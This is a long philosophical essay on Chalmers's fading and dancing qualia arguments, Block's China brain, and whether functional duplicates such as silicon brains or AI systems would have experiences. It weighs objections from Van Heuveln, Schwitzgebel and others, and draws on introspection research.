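Van Heuveln and colleagues agree that it would be very implausible for someone's colors to dance before their eyes while they reported no change, but they deny that Chalmers has described such a person. In their version, a switch connects the rest of Bob's brain either to his own visual cortex or to a silicon copy of it. They call the system CarboBob when it includes the natural cortex and SiliBob when it includes the copy. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so flipping the switch changes the experience.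 They accuse Chalmers of confusing this change of experience with an experience of change, which neither system need have. They suspect that readers miss the confusion because those readers picture an observer in the unchanged part of the brain who receives colors from each cortex in turn. There is no such observer, since the visual cortex is part of what has the experience.

Chalmers has replied that the argument only requires a single subject whose experience changes. He keeps the replaced region small because replacing a small part of someone's visual cortex is unlikely to turn them into someone else. If 10 percent of the brain seems too much, 5 percent is enough, and when D is 100 some step would still cover at least 5 just-noticeable differences. The setup guarantees that the subject cannot notice the change, which is what Chalmers finds absurd.

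The reply is convincing about the number of subjects. Most people would say that a patient who lost a similar amount of tissue in a stroke was still the same person. Van Heuveln and colleagues leave the number open, because one can reasonably distinguish individuals by either physical makeup or functional organization. But if any physical difference were enough, each of us would become a new individual whenever our molecules changed. Someone who counts by physical makeup has to explain why a small silicon circuit makes a new individual when a small change of tissue does not.

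They also imagine a more drastic switch, in which each flip creates a copy of Bob's entire brain in the other material and destroys the old one. SiliBob would then be just as he would have been if CarboBob had never existed, so CarboBob's experience of red could not affect what SiliBob experiences. They consider this case similar enough to the original to justify the same answer. But Chalmers already accepts that replacing half a brain might create a new person, so replacing the whole brain is a poor guide to what happens when a surgeon replaces a small part.

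### What the subject would remember

Van Heuveln and colleagues raise a stronger objection based on memory. To experience a change from red to blue, a person has to compare the present color with an earlier one. They argue that the brain cannot store past experiences, because on Chalmers's own view experiences are not physical states. To remember a color, the brain must reconstruct it with some of the mechanisms that originally produced it. If those mechanisms are in the part that the surgeon switches, SiliBob sees a blue apple and also remembers it as blue, so he experiences no change in color.

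This makes his failure to notice much less strange. He is right that the apple he sees matches the apple he remembers, but he is wrong about the past because the switch has altered what he uses to remember. He would make this mistake however rational or attentive he was. Chalmers says we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the possibility that the world began five minutes ago. The comparison also helps Chalmers's critics, since a person who came into existence five minutes ago with a full set of false memories could be perfectly rational.

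The strength of this objection depends on where the brain reconstructs remembered colors. Van Heuveln and colleagues replace the whole visual cortex and assume that the reconstruction happens there. Chalmers could choose a smaller circuit. If the remembered color depended on neurons outside that circuit, the subject would see blue, remember red, and still judge that nothing had changed, which would be as absurd as Chalmers says. But he would have to show that seeing a color and remembering it can depend on separate mechanisms.

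Another way to repair the argument is to remove memory from it. Each half of the visual field depends mainly on the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Suppose the surgeon switches only the circuit for the left half. A person looking at a large red wall would see it as half blue and half red at the same time, but would judge it to be all one color. A false memory could not explain this mistake. The repair assumes that the color in each half depends only on its own circuit, which someone could deny if they think an experience belongs to the activity of the whole brain. The repaired argument also no longer relies on qualia changing over time, so the person resembles Joe, who is also wrong about which of the colors in front of him look alike.

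### Does the switch change the system?

One could object that a brain with a switch and a spare circuit has parts that ordinary brains lack, so it no longer has the original functional organization and organizational invariance does not apply to it. This is true if the spare circuit counts as a component. But every system has many organizations, and nothing else in the brain depends on the idle circuit. If the idle circuit is left out, the rest matches an ordinary brain component for component, both before and after the flip. The objection matters only if the idle circuit affects experience merely by being there.

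Another objection is that the switching itself might cause a change the person could notice. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, supposes that brain processes are partly random, so two circuits with the same inputs could drift into different states. Aides compares them to a program that produces a slightly different video each time it runs. Two of these videos may each look normal, but a viewer could easily see that something was wrong with a third video that alternated between their frames. Similarly, rapid switching between the two circuits might produce signals that neither would produce alone.

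This limits how the surgeon can operate, but the argument against inverted qualia still works. Circuits whose states have drifted apart are not functional isomorphs, because isomorphs must be in corresponding states. The surgeon could copy the active circuit's state to the spare one just before the flip, and Chalmers's argument needs only one flip. Besides, Aides describes a flicker caused by mismatched signals. A person would notice the same flicker if both circuits were made of neurons and both produced red, so noticing it would not amount to noticing a change from red to blue.

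### Why the fading argument may be stronger

In 1995 Chalmers called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia, because the switch works immediately and the subject fails to notice something "so striking and dynamic". He kept this ranking in his 1996 book but later changed his mind. Mogensen cites a footnote from 2010 for the change but does not give the reason.

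The point about memory would be a good reason, because if SiliBob remembers the apple as blue, nothing striking or dynamic happens from his point of view. At each moment it seems to him that he has been seeing one steady color, and only someone who knew what both circuits produced could tell that the colors had changed. Joe, by contrast, is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so neither a false memory nor a change of subject can explain his mistake.

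If the dancing qualia argument is the weaker one, Chalmers has a better case that isomorphs have some experience than that they have the same experiences as the original. This matters less for the China brain than for Robot's colors, because those who find a conscious crowd absurd think it has no experience at all, not that it sees blue instead of red.

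## The China brain and the case that function is not enough

The absurdity of crediting a crowd with experience depends partly on what the crowd does. Before the China brain, Block describes a smaller system, a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. The body's sensory neurons light up a bank of lamps inside the head, and a set of buttons controls its motor neurons. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. Each man carries out one entry of a machine table, which gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. One man's only job, for instance, is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and lamp 17 is on. If the table describes you adequately, the men together simulate you, although none of them needs much intelligence.

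Block thought the nation version more likely to be physically possible. In this version, someone converts the Chinese government to functionalism and persuades its officials to realize a human mind for an hour. The citizens' radios replace the lamps and buttons, and satellites visible throughout the country display the letter that was on the card. Block sees nothing absurd in connecting a person to their brain by radio, and he imagines a future in which people send their brains out for cleaning while they go about their business.

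Block anticipates two objections to this arrangement. The first is that a flood on the Yangtze could disrupt the system by distracting the citizens, while floods are not among the inputs to a human mind. Block replies that whoever describes a system decides what counts as its inputs. Here only signals from the artificial body count, so the flood would be a breakdown, like a bomb going off in a computer. The second objection is that the crowd would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block replies that we might one day meet intelligent beings who lived so slowly that we could follow them only with time-lapse photography, and he thinks it would be crude to deny them minds for that reason.

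Block calls his argument from this crowd the Absent Qualia Argument. If an experience were identical to a state in the machine table, the crowd would have the experience whenever it was in that state. Anyone who doubts that the crowd feels anything therefore has a reason to doubt that the experience and the state are identical.

### What the crowd copies

A machine table can capture more or less of a person. Some functionalists define mental states by the causal relations that common sense recognizes, such as the tendency of pain to cause worry. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, leave it to scientific psychology to discover the relevant relations, including those among unconscious processes. A crowd might copy the relations that either group uses, or it might copy your neurons, and Block's judgment about the crowd depends on which of these it copies.

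| Duplicate | What it shares with you | What Block thinks of its experience |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday duplicate | The causal relations that common sense recognizes | He doubts that it has any mental states, and especially experience |
| Psychological duplicate | Everything in a complete scientific psychology | He grants it beliefs but still doubts that it has experience |
| Neural duplicate | Your psychology and the pattern of signals among your neurons | His intuition "seems to founder" |
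| Colonist made of elementary-particle people | Your psychology and your physiology | He thinks it feels pain as you do |

Philosophers who discuss the case do not always say which duplicate they mean. Phillips, reviewing the collection *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, criticizes Michael Tye for this. Tye uses the crowd to argue that experience depends on history. He compares the crowd to a large corporation, which suits an everyday duplicate, but later describes it as having one person for each neuron, which makes the comparison much less apt.

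The neural duplicate matters most for the conflict with Chalmers, because a series of neuron replacements leads to it and to neither of the coarser ones. Block mentions it only in an endnote, where he imagines a billion little men who each simulate one neuron. He remarks that the result would have psychological mechanisms like yours but would resemble you neurologically only at a very abstract level. Block was thus unsure about the version that claim (1) concerns, and people who find it just as absurd as the others cannot cite his 1978 paper in support.

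### The argument behind the doubt

Block does not treat the intuition as decisive even for the everyday duplicate. People once found it obvious that the earth stands still, and linguists accept "The horse raced past the barn fell" as grammatical although it sounds wrong. His rule is therefore to reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine.

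He then argues that functionalism based on common sense fails this test. Its defenders say that truisms about mental states such as pain determine what those states are. Block replies that the truisms are often wrong and sometimes do not exist. Drinkers recognize the taste of tannin in wine at once, but few people know anything about its typical causes or effects. If people know equally little about the causes and effects of two different sensations, the truisms cannot distinguish them, and the functionalist has to count them as one.

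On Phillips's reconstruction, Block also has a positive reason for the doubt. He assumes that mentality belongs to the subject matter of psychology, physiology or both, and the everyday duplicate need not resemble us psychologically or physiologically. Its behavior is poor evidence of a mind, because people designed it to mimic us. That design best explains why its artificial body screams and winces. Our own screams can't be explained this way, because nobody designed human beings to mimic anything.

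This reasoning does not apply unchanged to the psychological duplicate. Every true psychological theory about you is also true of that crowd, and Block accepts that this is an excellent reason to think the crowd has whatever states psychology deals with. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, report that he thinks the China brain is intelligent and has beliefs and desires, because he thinks computation and function are enough for these. To argue against functionalism, he therefore has to show that experience is different.

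He gives two reasons to think so. The first is that it seems possible for functionally equivalent people to have swapped color experiences, but not swapped beliefs. Suppose a doctor fits one of two identical twins with color-inverting lenses at birth. By the age of 21, both twins use color words normally and are functionally equivalent, but it at least makes sense to suppose that grass looks to one as fire hydrants look to the other. If one person believes that p is true and q is false, however, and another believes the reverse, it is hard to see how the two could be functionally equivalent.

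Block's other reason concerns where psychological explanation ends. A program can explain how a simple computer multiplies by repeatedly adding 1, but explaining how it adds 1 takes a wiring diagram. Psychologists similarly break the mind down into basic operations, such as checking whether two items match, and leave physiologists to explain how the brain performs them. A little man could perform them just as well. Experiments on how sensation varies with a stimulus would give the same results for the crowd as for you, so Block concludes that they cannot reveal whether the crowd has sensations. He thinks it more reasonable to suppose, tentatively, that experience depends on the physical or chemical nature of our information processing.

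This second reason works better against psychofunctionalism than against Chalmers, because the law of nature he proposes could connect organization with experience even if no psychological theory explained the connection.

Block also considers an objection that resembles the case against Joe. If the psychological duplicate shares your beliefs, it believes that it has a headache whenever you believe that you have one, and it is hard to see how it could be wrong about that. Block thinks people can be wrong about whether they are in pain. Even if they cannot, he says, the objection does not help the functionalist, because it would follow that a crowd without pain does not believe it is in pain, and then belief would not be a functional state either. But his crowd has no experience at all, so it resembles Robot rather than Joe, and his reply does not settle the harder case of Joe.

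### The elementary-particle people

Block invented the tiny people who imitate electrons and protons to answer a proposal of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam wanted to avoid ascribing pain to a swarm of bees, so he stipulated that nothing can feel pain if it consists of parts that could each feel pain on their own. Taken literally, this would mean that pregnant women cannot feel pain. A more careful version excludes only systems whose sentient parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization. If Block is right that the colonist who has spent years eating and breathing the imitation matter still feels pain, this version is false too, because the tiny people are sentient and the colonist's body would have no organization without them. The stipulation might even exclude ordinary people, since patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected behave as if each hemisphere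 had the organization of a sentient being.

The China brain and the colonist both contain other minds, but only the China brain seems unconscious, so the presence of other minds cannot explain the intuition. The pilots alter only the colonist's microphysics, so no psychologist or neurophysiologist could detect a difference, whereas the citizens replace the mechanisms that those scientists study. Block infers that our intuitions partly reflect a reasonable belief that mental states depend on having a psychology or physiology roughly like ours.

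The two cases also differ in ways that could mislead us. The colonist starts as an ordinary person and changes gradually, which encourages us to assume that their experience continues. Block removes this feature by imagining that the colonists included the parents of the person you married, who has therefore consisted of imitation matter from birth. He also does not think it makes much difference whether the pilots are trying to simulate a human being. He reports that his judgment does not change, but he offers no other evidence.

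### Are brains any more plausible?

Chalmers concludes that intuition is a poor guide to what is naturally possible, because a mass of neurons seems no more promising a basis for consciousness than a crowd. Block had raised the same difficulty, asking whether a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is really a better candidate than a group of little men. He answers that each of us knows that we have a brain and experiences. This gives us an overwhelming reason to set aside any doubt about brains, and we have no comparable reason in the case of crowds.

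Block is right that we have direct evidence of experience in brains but not in crowds. But if brains also strike us as unlikely to have experiences, then intuition is wrong in the one case we can check, and it is hard to see why we should trust it about crowds. If we grant both points, the intuition is only weak evidence that a crowd would feel nothing. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off, and he introduced the neuron swap to break it. By Block's own rule, an absurd consequence counts against a doctrine only when nothing else supports that consequence. The replacement arguments, if they work, would provide independent support for it.

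Block also considers a related challenge, which is what he would say if X-rays showed trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out one entry of his machine table. He cannot decide whether he would know for certain that he had experiences. If he would not know, his own experience would be in doubt like that of any other such system. If he would know, the story assumes that a head full of fleas can have experience, which is what he doubts. He compares the challenge to asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God.

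Searle argued against computational theories of thought by claiming that someone who knew no Chinese could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. In his 1980 commentary *What Intuitions about Homunculi Don't Show*, Block applied his caution about intuitions to this argument. He objected that an intuition that some system does not think should give way if there is good evidence for a theory on which it does. Searle replied that the man's failure to understand Chinese is a plain fact, not an intuition. Defenders of the China brain argument cannot give the same reply, because functionalists ascribe the experience to the system as a whole, and each citizen can report only what he or she feels.

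### Are there enough people?

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1981 that a billion people are far too few. The machine table needs an entry for every combination of state and input, and an input is a pattern of activity across all the sensory neurons. If each neuron is either on or off, every additional neuron doubles the number of patterns. Thirty neurons have 2³⁰ patterns, or about 1.07 billion, so with one person per entry, Block's billion citizens could not cover even a single state. One human retina has roughly a hundred million receptors, and the number of possible patterns across them has about thirty million digits.

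No planet could supply a crowd with one citizen for each entry. Block can still use the crowd to argue against identifying experience with a functional state, since that argument requires only that the crowd be metaphysically possible. But the crowd is not a counterexample to a law of nature, because the laws of nature do not allow it to exist.

A crowd needs far fewer people if each person stands in for a part of the system rather than for an entry in its complete table. The toy system of three lamps has eight combinations of on and off, and a signal may or may not arrive, so its table has sixteen entries. Three people can run it if each follows the rule for one lamp. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons and China has about 1.4 billion people, so each citizen would have to stand in for about 61 neurons. Even if everyone on earth took part, each person would still have to stand in for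 about ten.

Sharing out neurons in this way preserves the organization as long as each citizen keeps a separate record for every neuron and updates it by its own rule, but the process is extremely slow. If a citizen needed one second per neuron, a single update of the whole brain would take about a minute. If each update covered a millisecond of brain activity, Block's hour would yield only 60 milliseconds of mental life, and one second of it would take almost seventeen hours. These figures underestimate the delay, because a real neuron may receive signals from thousands of others. Anyone who accepts Block's reply about time-lapse photography, however, should not object to the delay.

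Having each person play a neuron instead of a table entry also makes the crowd a different kind of duplicate. The crowd with one person per table entry, coordinated by a single letter displayed on satellites, has no parts that correspond to neurons and could never exist. A crowd that runs a brain neuron by neuron is at least closer to being possible, and Block's intuition about it was much less clear.

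### From the Harder Problem to role and realizer

Block later stopped relying on the China brain example and asked how anyone could find out whether a system unlike us is conscious. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) contrasts deflationists, who think we can analyze consciousness in terms of thought, representation or function by reflection alone, with phenomenal realists, who deny this and hold that consciousness is something real. The hard problem is to explain why a given brain state comes with experience, and Block notes that it could trouble someone who had no conception of other people. His "Harder Problem" is about what we could know and arises from the problem of other minds.

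His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, whom he defines as an everyday duplicate with a different physical basis, such as silicon chips. In a passage that Pautz and Stoljar quote, he writes that we have no conception of a rational ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he is not. In human beings, the everyday organization and its physical basis always occur together, so studying more human beings will not show which of the two our experience depends on.

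This is more cautious than claim (1), since it leaves open whether the android has experiences. Chalmers could reply that the neuron swap provides the kind of ground Block finds missing, because we can change the physical basis while keeping the organization fixed, and then ask what the subject could fail to notice. But the swap preserves organization at the level of neurons, while Data shares with us only the organization that common sense recognizes, so even a successful replacement argument would not settle whether he is conscious.

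In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published online in 2025 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, Block returned to the distinction between roles, which computational processes fill in the brain, and the biological mechanisms that realize them. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a summary of the paper on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, Block argues that many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that these "subcomputational" realizers are necessary too. If they are, a neural duplicate made of people would lack the realizers needed for consciousness, even though it had all the right roles.

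One could object that the realizers are also doing computation, on a smaller scale. SelfAwarePatterns reports that Block admits this dispute can arise but holds that at some lower level we reach something that is not computational. He may well be right, but that would not show that experience depends on that level. A chip could copy the behavior of each ion channel in a neuron as well as the neuron's overall response. It would then share some of what had counted as the realizer, and a defender of the biological view would have to say whether that was enough.

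The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block about the paper, says that Block would accept different chemical reactions if they carried out the same sort of physiology. If this is right, Block and Chalmers disagree partly about how closely an artificial brain must copy ours to be conscious. Both would accept one whose parts worked enough like ours, but Chalmers thinks that the pattern of signals among neurons is enough, and Block suspects that it is not. The China brain copies only that pattern, so they disagree about whether it would be conscious.

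Carroll adds that Anil Seth goes further by emphasizing the biological material itself. Seth asks in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* whether AI systems could be conscious as well as intelligent, and Block replied in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with *A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)*. The mention of invertebrates suggests that Block does not think being alive and having a nervous system is enough for consciousness. In the interview with Carroll, he calls it a "real possibility" that machines could have access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, without any experience.

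### Why stop at biology?

Phillips asks why the biological level should be the one that matters. Block dismisses doubts about brains by saying that we have brains and we have experiences. But we are also made of elementary particles, and we also process information. Someone who thought that the colonist made of elementary-particle people felt nothing could adapt Block's argument about psychology and say that nothing in physiology, as we can now conceive it, explains experience. Block could hardly deny this premise, since he begins *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* by saying that we cannot see how to explain a conscious state by its neurological basis.

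Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory that fits the data, which would favor psychofunctionalism. He also raises the possibility that consciousness is not a scientific kind. Wit, for example, is real, but nobody expects to explain it in terms of neurotransmitters. Similarly, someone who thinks psychology leaves out experience doesn't have to look for it in physiology.

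Block can say more for his choice of level than Phillips allows. Our bodies constantly exchange molecules with the environment, and we carry on as before provided that the electrochemical mechanisms of the synapse stay the same. This gives us some reason to think that nothing below those mechanisms matters. We have no similar evidence about what happens when the mechanisms change but the processing stays the same. Drugs that act on synapses can alter experience, but they also alter the processing. The evidence therefore supports choosing a level at least as high as physiology, but it doesn't settle whether to choose a higher one.

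Block also imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it so that its financial magnitudes affect one another just as the sheikh's own mental states do. These magnitudes can be as artificial as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block considers it as certain as anything in the philosophy of mind that the economy would have no mental states. A functionalist can exclude the economy by requiring particular kinds of physical inputs and outputs, but Block argues that any such requirement will also exclude some possible creature that does have a mind. Chalmers's definition of functional organization has no such requirement and leaves open what the components are. If the sheikh could find 86 billion magnitudes that depended on one another as a person's neurons do, organizational invariance would imply that Bolivia's economy had that person's experiences.

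## Can a rational person be wholly wrong about their own experience?

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on claim (4), that a rational, attentive and unimpaired subject is not massively wrong about their own experience. Each argument ends with a person who would be a counterexample to this claim. Joe judges that his pale experience is vivid, and the man with the switch in his head judges that his apple has stayed red. If such people could exist, neither argument would show that isomorphs have experiences like ours.

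The claim is about introspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. Hardly anyone thinks it is perfect. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness*, writes that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the center of one's visual field. It is much less reliable about experiences we are not attending to. Some people say they feel their shoes all day, while others say they feel them only when they think about them, and it is hard to know whom to believe.

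Joe, however, is wrong about easy cases, such as his headache and the red of a uniform he is looking straight at. A critic of claim (4) therefore has to explain why Joe's introspection would fail where ours works best, and the ordinary failings of introspection don't explain that.

### Why believe Joe but not Robot?

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) begins by asking whom the argument is supposed to persuade. People who already believe Robot when it says that it sees vivid red do not need an argument. Chalmers is addressing people who suspect that Robot might say this without experiencing anything, because it lacks the right biochemistry. They already take seriously the idea that a system could have Chalmers's functional organization and report experiences it does not have. Yet Chalmers expects them to find it incredible that Joe, who has the same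 organization, does this.

A system with one living neuron left is almost exactly like Robot, so anyone who distrusts Robot's reports should distrust this system's too. Chalmers could answer that experience would have disappeared long before that point, and that the cases that matter are nearer the middle. Schwitzgebel therefore considers two systems close together in that range. Suppose a doubter thinks that if Robot has no experience, neither does a brain that is 70 percent silicon, but is unsure about one that is 65 percent silicon. They distrust the 70 percent brain's reports for the same reason they distrust Robot's. It is unclear why they should trust the 65 percent brain's reports, since the same organization produces the same words. One could start by trusting ordinary people and extend that trust toward Robot, or start by distrusting Robot and extend that distrust toward ordinary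 people, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either.

On some views, a properly formed introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, so it cannot be false. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, count Chalmers's 2003 account of phenomenal belief among these views. Anyone who holds such a view and thinks Robot has no experience must say that Robot does not introspect, whatever its reports sound like. The doubter can then ask whether Joe introspects, or whether his reports come from the same process as Robot's, so insisting that introspection is infallible does not settle the question.

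Chalmers can reply that his generalization applies only to conscious beings, and Robot is not conscious. He also doesn't need anyone to trust Joe's reports, because he argues from what we know about ordinary people that nobody like Joe exists.

But if Robot is possible, Joe's mistake should not surprise us further, because most of what seems incredible about Joe is already true of Robot. Robot's chips make it say everything a conscious person would say, including "I see bright red", though it has no experience. Joe has the same organization and a little experience. Because his organization is fixed, that experience cannot correct what he says or, on a functional account, what he judges.

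The argument can still change the minds of people who had not seen what their views imply. Many who doubt that a machine could be conscious also assume that nobody could fail to notice their own headache fading. The replacement series shows that these two views conflict unless experience can vanish all at once. Chalmers wants people to give up the doubt about machines, but they could just as reasonably give up the assumption that we would notice.

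### Why introspection would fail

Schwitzgebel explains Joe's mistake with a deliberately crude model, which he and Udell had already used against a proposed test for machine consciousness. Suppose that a single module in the brain does all the introspecting. To find out whether you are experiencing red, it queries your visual cortex and bases its judgment on the signal that comes back. Now suppose that a surgeon leaves the module alone but replaces the relevant part of the visual cortex with silicon, which works the same way but produces no experience of red. The silicon sends back the signal that normally accompanies red, just as the neurons would have, so you judge that you are experiencing red.

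He compares this to looking at a tree 50 feet away in good light. Your eyes are reliable in these conditions, so if the tree looks green, it almost certainly is. But suppose someone replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that turns the red light green before it reaches you. You will unsurprisingly judge that the tree is green, however good your eyesight is. You are rational, attentive and unimpaired, but you are wrong because the device has broken the usual connection between the tree's color and the light that reaches your eyes.

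Probably no brain contains such a module, but the argument does not depend on one. An isomorph's parts go through the same states whether or not any experience accompanies them, so any process that turns those states into a report must produce the same report either way. Schwitzgebel makes this general point in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), and in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) he calls gradual replacement "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail."

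Chalmers would accept most of this, since he also derived Joe's mistake from Joe's organization. He and Schwitzgebel disagree about why introspection works in ordinary people. Chalmers treats its accuracy as a basic fact about conscious, rational beings, which we should expect to hold in Joe as well. Schwitzgebel treats it as the result of a mechanism, which can be reliable in one setting and useless in another. Even if we learned that good eyesight had never misled anyone about trees, we would not expect it to defeat the color-changing device.

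The number of Joe's mistakes also matters less on this account. It would be astonishing if a sensible person made so many unrelated errors, but Joe's errors all have the same cause. Similarly, someone who looked at a forest through the color-changing device would be wrong about every red tree for a single reason.

The comparison with vision has a weakness. Light has to carry information from a tree to the person who sees it, but it is less obvious that anything has to carry information from a pain to the person who feels it. Perhaps there is no gap between having a vivid experience and registering it, and so no place for a misleading signal.

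Schwitzgebel considers a model of this kind, on which you experience red whenever the introspection module represents red. The surgeon could then replace the visual cortex without affecting your experience, which would change only when silicon replaced the module. But silicon would then be producing the introspective judgments, and someone who doubts that Robot introspects would also doubt that you do. The explanation of the mistake therefore depends on the order of replacement. If the surgeon replaces the module last, living tissue makes false judgments because it receives misleading signals, but if the surgeon replaces it first, the system may not be introspecting. Real introspection is presumably more complicated than either model, and Schwitzgebel thinks Chalmers has to show that no blend of the two explanations would apply to it.

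Both models also apply to the switch. If the surgeon switches only a visual circuit, the module receives the same signal from each version and cannot distinguish them. This holds even when memory plays no part, as with the wall that looks half blue and half red to someone who judges it to be all one color. If the surgeon switches the module, Schwitzgebel says, the subject has no concept or memory suited to tracking the change. He thinks something similar happens when you blink and a shade of maroon looks slightly different afterward, though he concedes that a change from red to green is far larger. The comparison is weak, because we miss the change in maroon when our color concepts and color memory are too coarse to register it, whereas the man with the switch can easily tell red from green in every other situation.

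### An awkward coincidence

If identical signals can mislead Joe, why do they not mislead us? A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Mogensen's paper points out that a living brain and a detailed simulation of it would have the same beliefs about their own qualia, because introspection is sensitive only to causal structure, which the two share. It would be a surprising coincidence if only the living brain were conscious, since both would have formed their beliefs in the same way and we would just happen to be the kind of system for which those beliefs are true.

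How awkward this is depends on what experience is. If experiencing red is a biological state of the visual cortex, then in a living brain the experience causes the signal that leads you to judge that you are experiencing red. Your judgment is then no more a coincidence than a correct judgment that a tree is green. When silicon replaces the neurons, something else causes the same signal. A physicalist who holds this biological view can therefore explain why we are right and Joe is wrong.

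A dualist who holds the biological view has more trouble. If living tissue produces experience as something further, and experience has no effect on neural signals, we would have judged ourselves conscious even without it. Chalmers's nonreductive functionalism faces a similar difficulty if experience has no effects of its own, but his proposed law at least guarantees that experience is present whenever the relevant organization is. If the law instead ties experience to neurons, our introspective judgments are true, but identical judgments would be false in any system without neurons.

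### Is Joe unimpaired?

Claim (4) applies only to unimpaired subjects, and Block denies that Joe is unimpaired. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), as quoted by Schwitzgebel, Block counts Joe's pathology as "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable".

Chalmers describes Joe as "suffering from no functional pathology", which is true by definition, because Joe functions exactly as Chalmers does. Block objects that defining pathology by function begs the question. The people whose introspection we know to be reliable have brains that function normally and also consist of normal living tissue. The evidence does not show that normal function would be enough without normal tissue. If "unimpaired" in claim (4) means only functioning normally, the claim goes beyond the evidence. If it means healthy in every respect that might matter, the evidence supports the claim,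 but Joe may not be unimpaired in that sense.

Block counts Joe as unhealthy only because Joe's experience has faded, but this does not beg the question in turn. Chalmers himself introduced the fading, as a consequence of supposing that Robot has no experience. Within that supposition, Block is entitled to treat the fading as a fact about Joe and draw conclusions from it.

Chalmers can reply that Joe's supposed illness is unlike any other. Joe draws sensible inferences, his beliefs fit together, and he is thoughtful in conversation, so his reasoning has no flaw that treatment could correct. If rationality depends on how one thought leads to another, Joe is as rational as anyone. This is a persuasive case that Joe is rational, but it does not settle whether he is impaired, because the person looking at the red tree also reasons perfectly and still gets the color wrong.

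Chalmers also thinks it is a serious problem that accepting Joe's case implies "a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition". But a defender of the biological view can confine the dissociation to systems with artificial parts and go on trusting what living people report. The main drawback is a more complicated theory, in which the same judgment is good evidence of experience in one material and poor evidence in another. Schwitzgebel grants that treating every system in the series alike would be more elegant, but adds that the people Chalmers wants to persuade are those who suspect that nature is inelegant in just this way.

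### The search for a precedent

Chalmers's generalization is supposed to hold in every familiar case, but neurologists and psychologists have described people who make startling mistakes about what they see or feel. One of these cases would be a precedent for Joe only if the person's brain functioned as it does in someone who judges correctly, and the person was attending to the experience in question.

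| Case | Is the brain functioning as it would if the judgment were correct? | Is the person attending? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of blindness | No, the person cannot identify objects by sight | Yes, when someone asks about their sight |
| Denial of paralysis | No, the brain fails to register that a limb has not moved | Yes, when someone asks about the limb |
| Missing a change of conversation partner | No, a healthy brain fails to register a difference | To the partner, but perhaps not to the features that differ |
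| Missing the loss of color in peripheral vision | No, a healthy brain receives different signals and the judgment stays the same | Not in the main experiment, but yes in a follow-up |
| Joe | Yes | Yes |

People with Anton syndrome have gone blind, usually through damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, but insist that they can see. They may describe objects that are not there and make excuses when they walk into the furniture. Chalmers thinks they probably have no visual experience and are therefore greatly mistaken about it. He says that "anything goes" with such people, who might equally believe they are Napoleon, and he sets them aside because they are impaired.

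Some stroke patients deny that their left arm is paralyzed, and claim to have just raised it, but otherwise converse normally. So a person can evidently have a severe failure of self-knowledge without being irrational in general. But a doctor can expose the failure by asking a paralyzed patient to clap, or by asking a patient who denies being blind to count raised fingers, whereas Joe, in the fading qualia thought experiment, would pass every such test.

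These patients also may not be wrong about their experience. Someone with Anton syndrome might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. A paralyzed patient who tries to raise an arm might have the feeling of raising it. They would be wrong about where the experience came from, or about their own body, but right about what the experience was like.

Healthy people also miss large changes. In Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin's 1998 study, *Failure to Detect Changes to People During a Real-World Interaction*, an experimenter stopped pedestrians on a college campus to ask for directions. While they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place. Only seven of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else.

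The pedestrians had been attending to the man in front of them, though perhaps not to his face or his clothes. Their failure to notice the change, known as change blindness, resembles the dancing qualia case more than the fading one. A pedestrian could have been entirely right about how each man looked at the time and never have compared them. Joe's mistakes are about his present experience, and comparing it with the past would not reveal them.

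Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson tested a situation closer to Joe's in *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision* (2020). People looked freely around real-world scenes in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and the researchers removed the color from everything except the area around where each person was looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5 percent of the display was in color, and almost a third of the observers did not notice. In a second experiment, the researchers told observers to attend to the periphery and measured how much color could be removed before they detected the change. These observers also failed to notice when a large part of the scene was gray.

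The observers could not easily discover their mistake, because color returned wherever they looked. Joe's attempts to check his experience would mislead him similarly. If the observers' peripheral experience did turn gray, then healthy, rational people did not notice losing color across most of their visual field, even though some of them were attending to that area. That would be a serious problem for a broad version of claim (4).

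But the experiment does not show what the observers experienced. Their brains may have filled in the missing color, in which case their experience stayed colorful. Or peripheral vision may never be as colorful as people suppose, in which case removing the color from the display made little difference to their experience, but many of us are wrong about our peripheral vision all the time. In either case, the observers were right about the center of their vision, which stayed in color, whereas Joe is wrong about the center of his as well.

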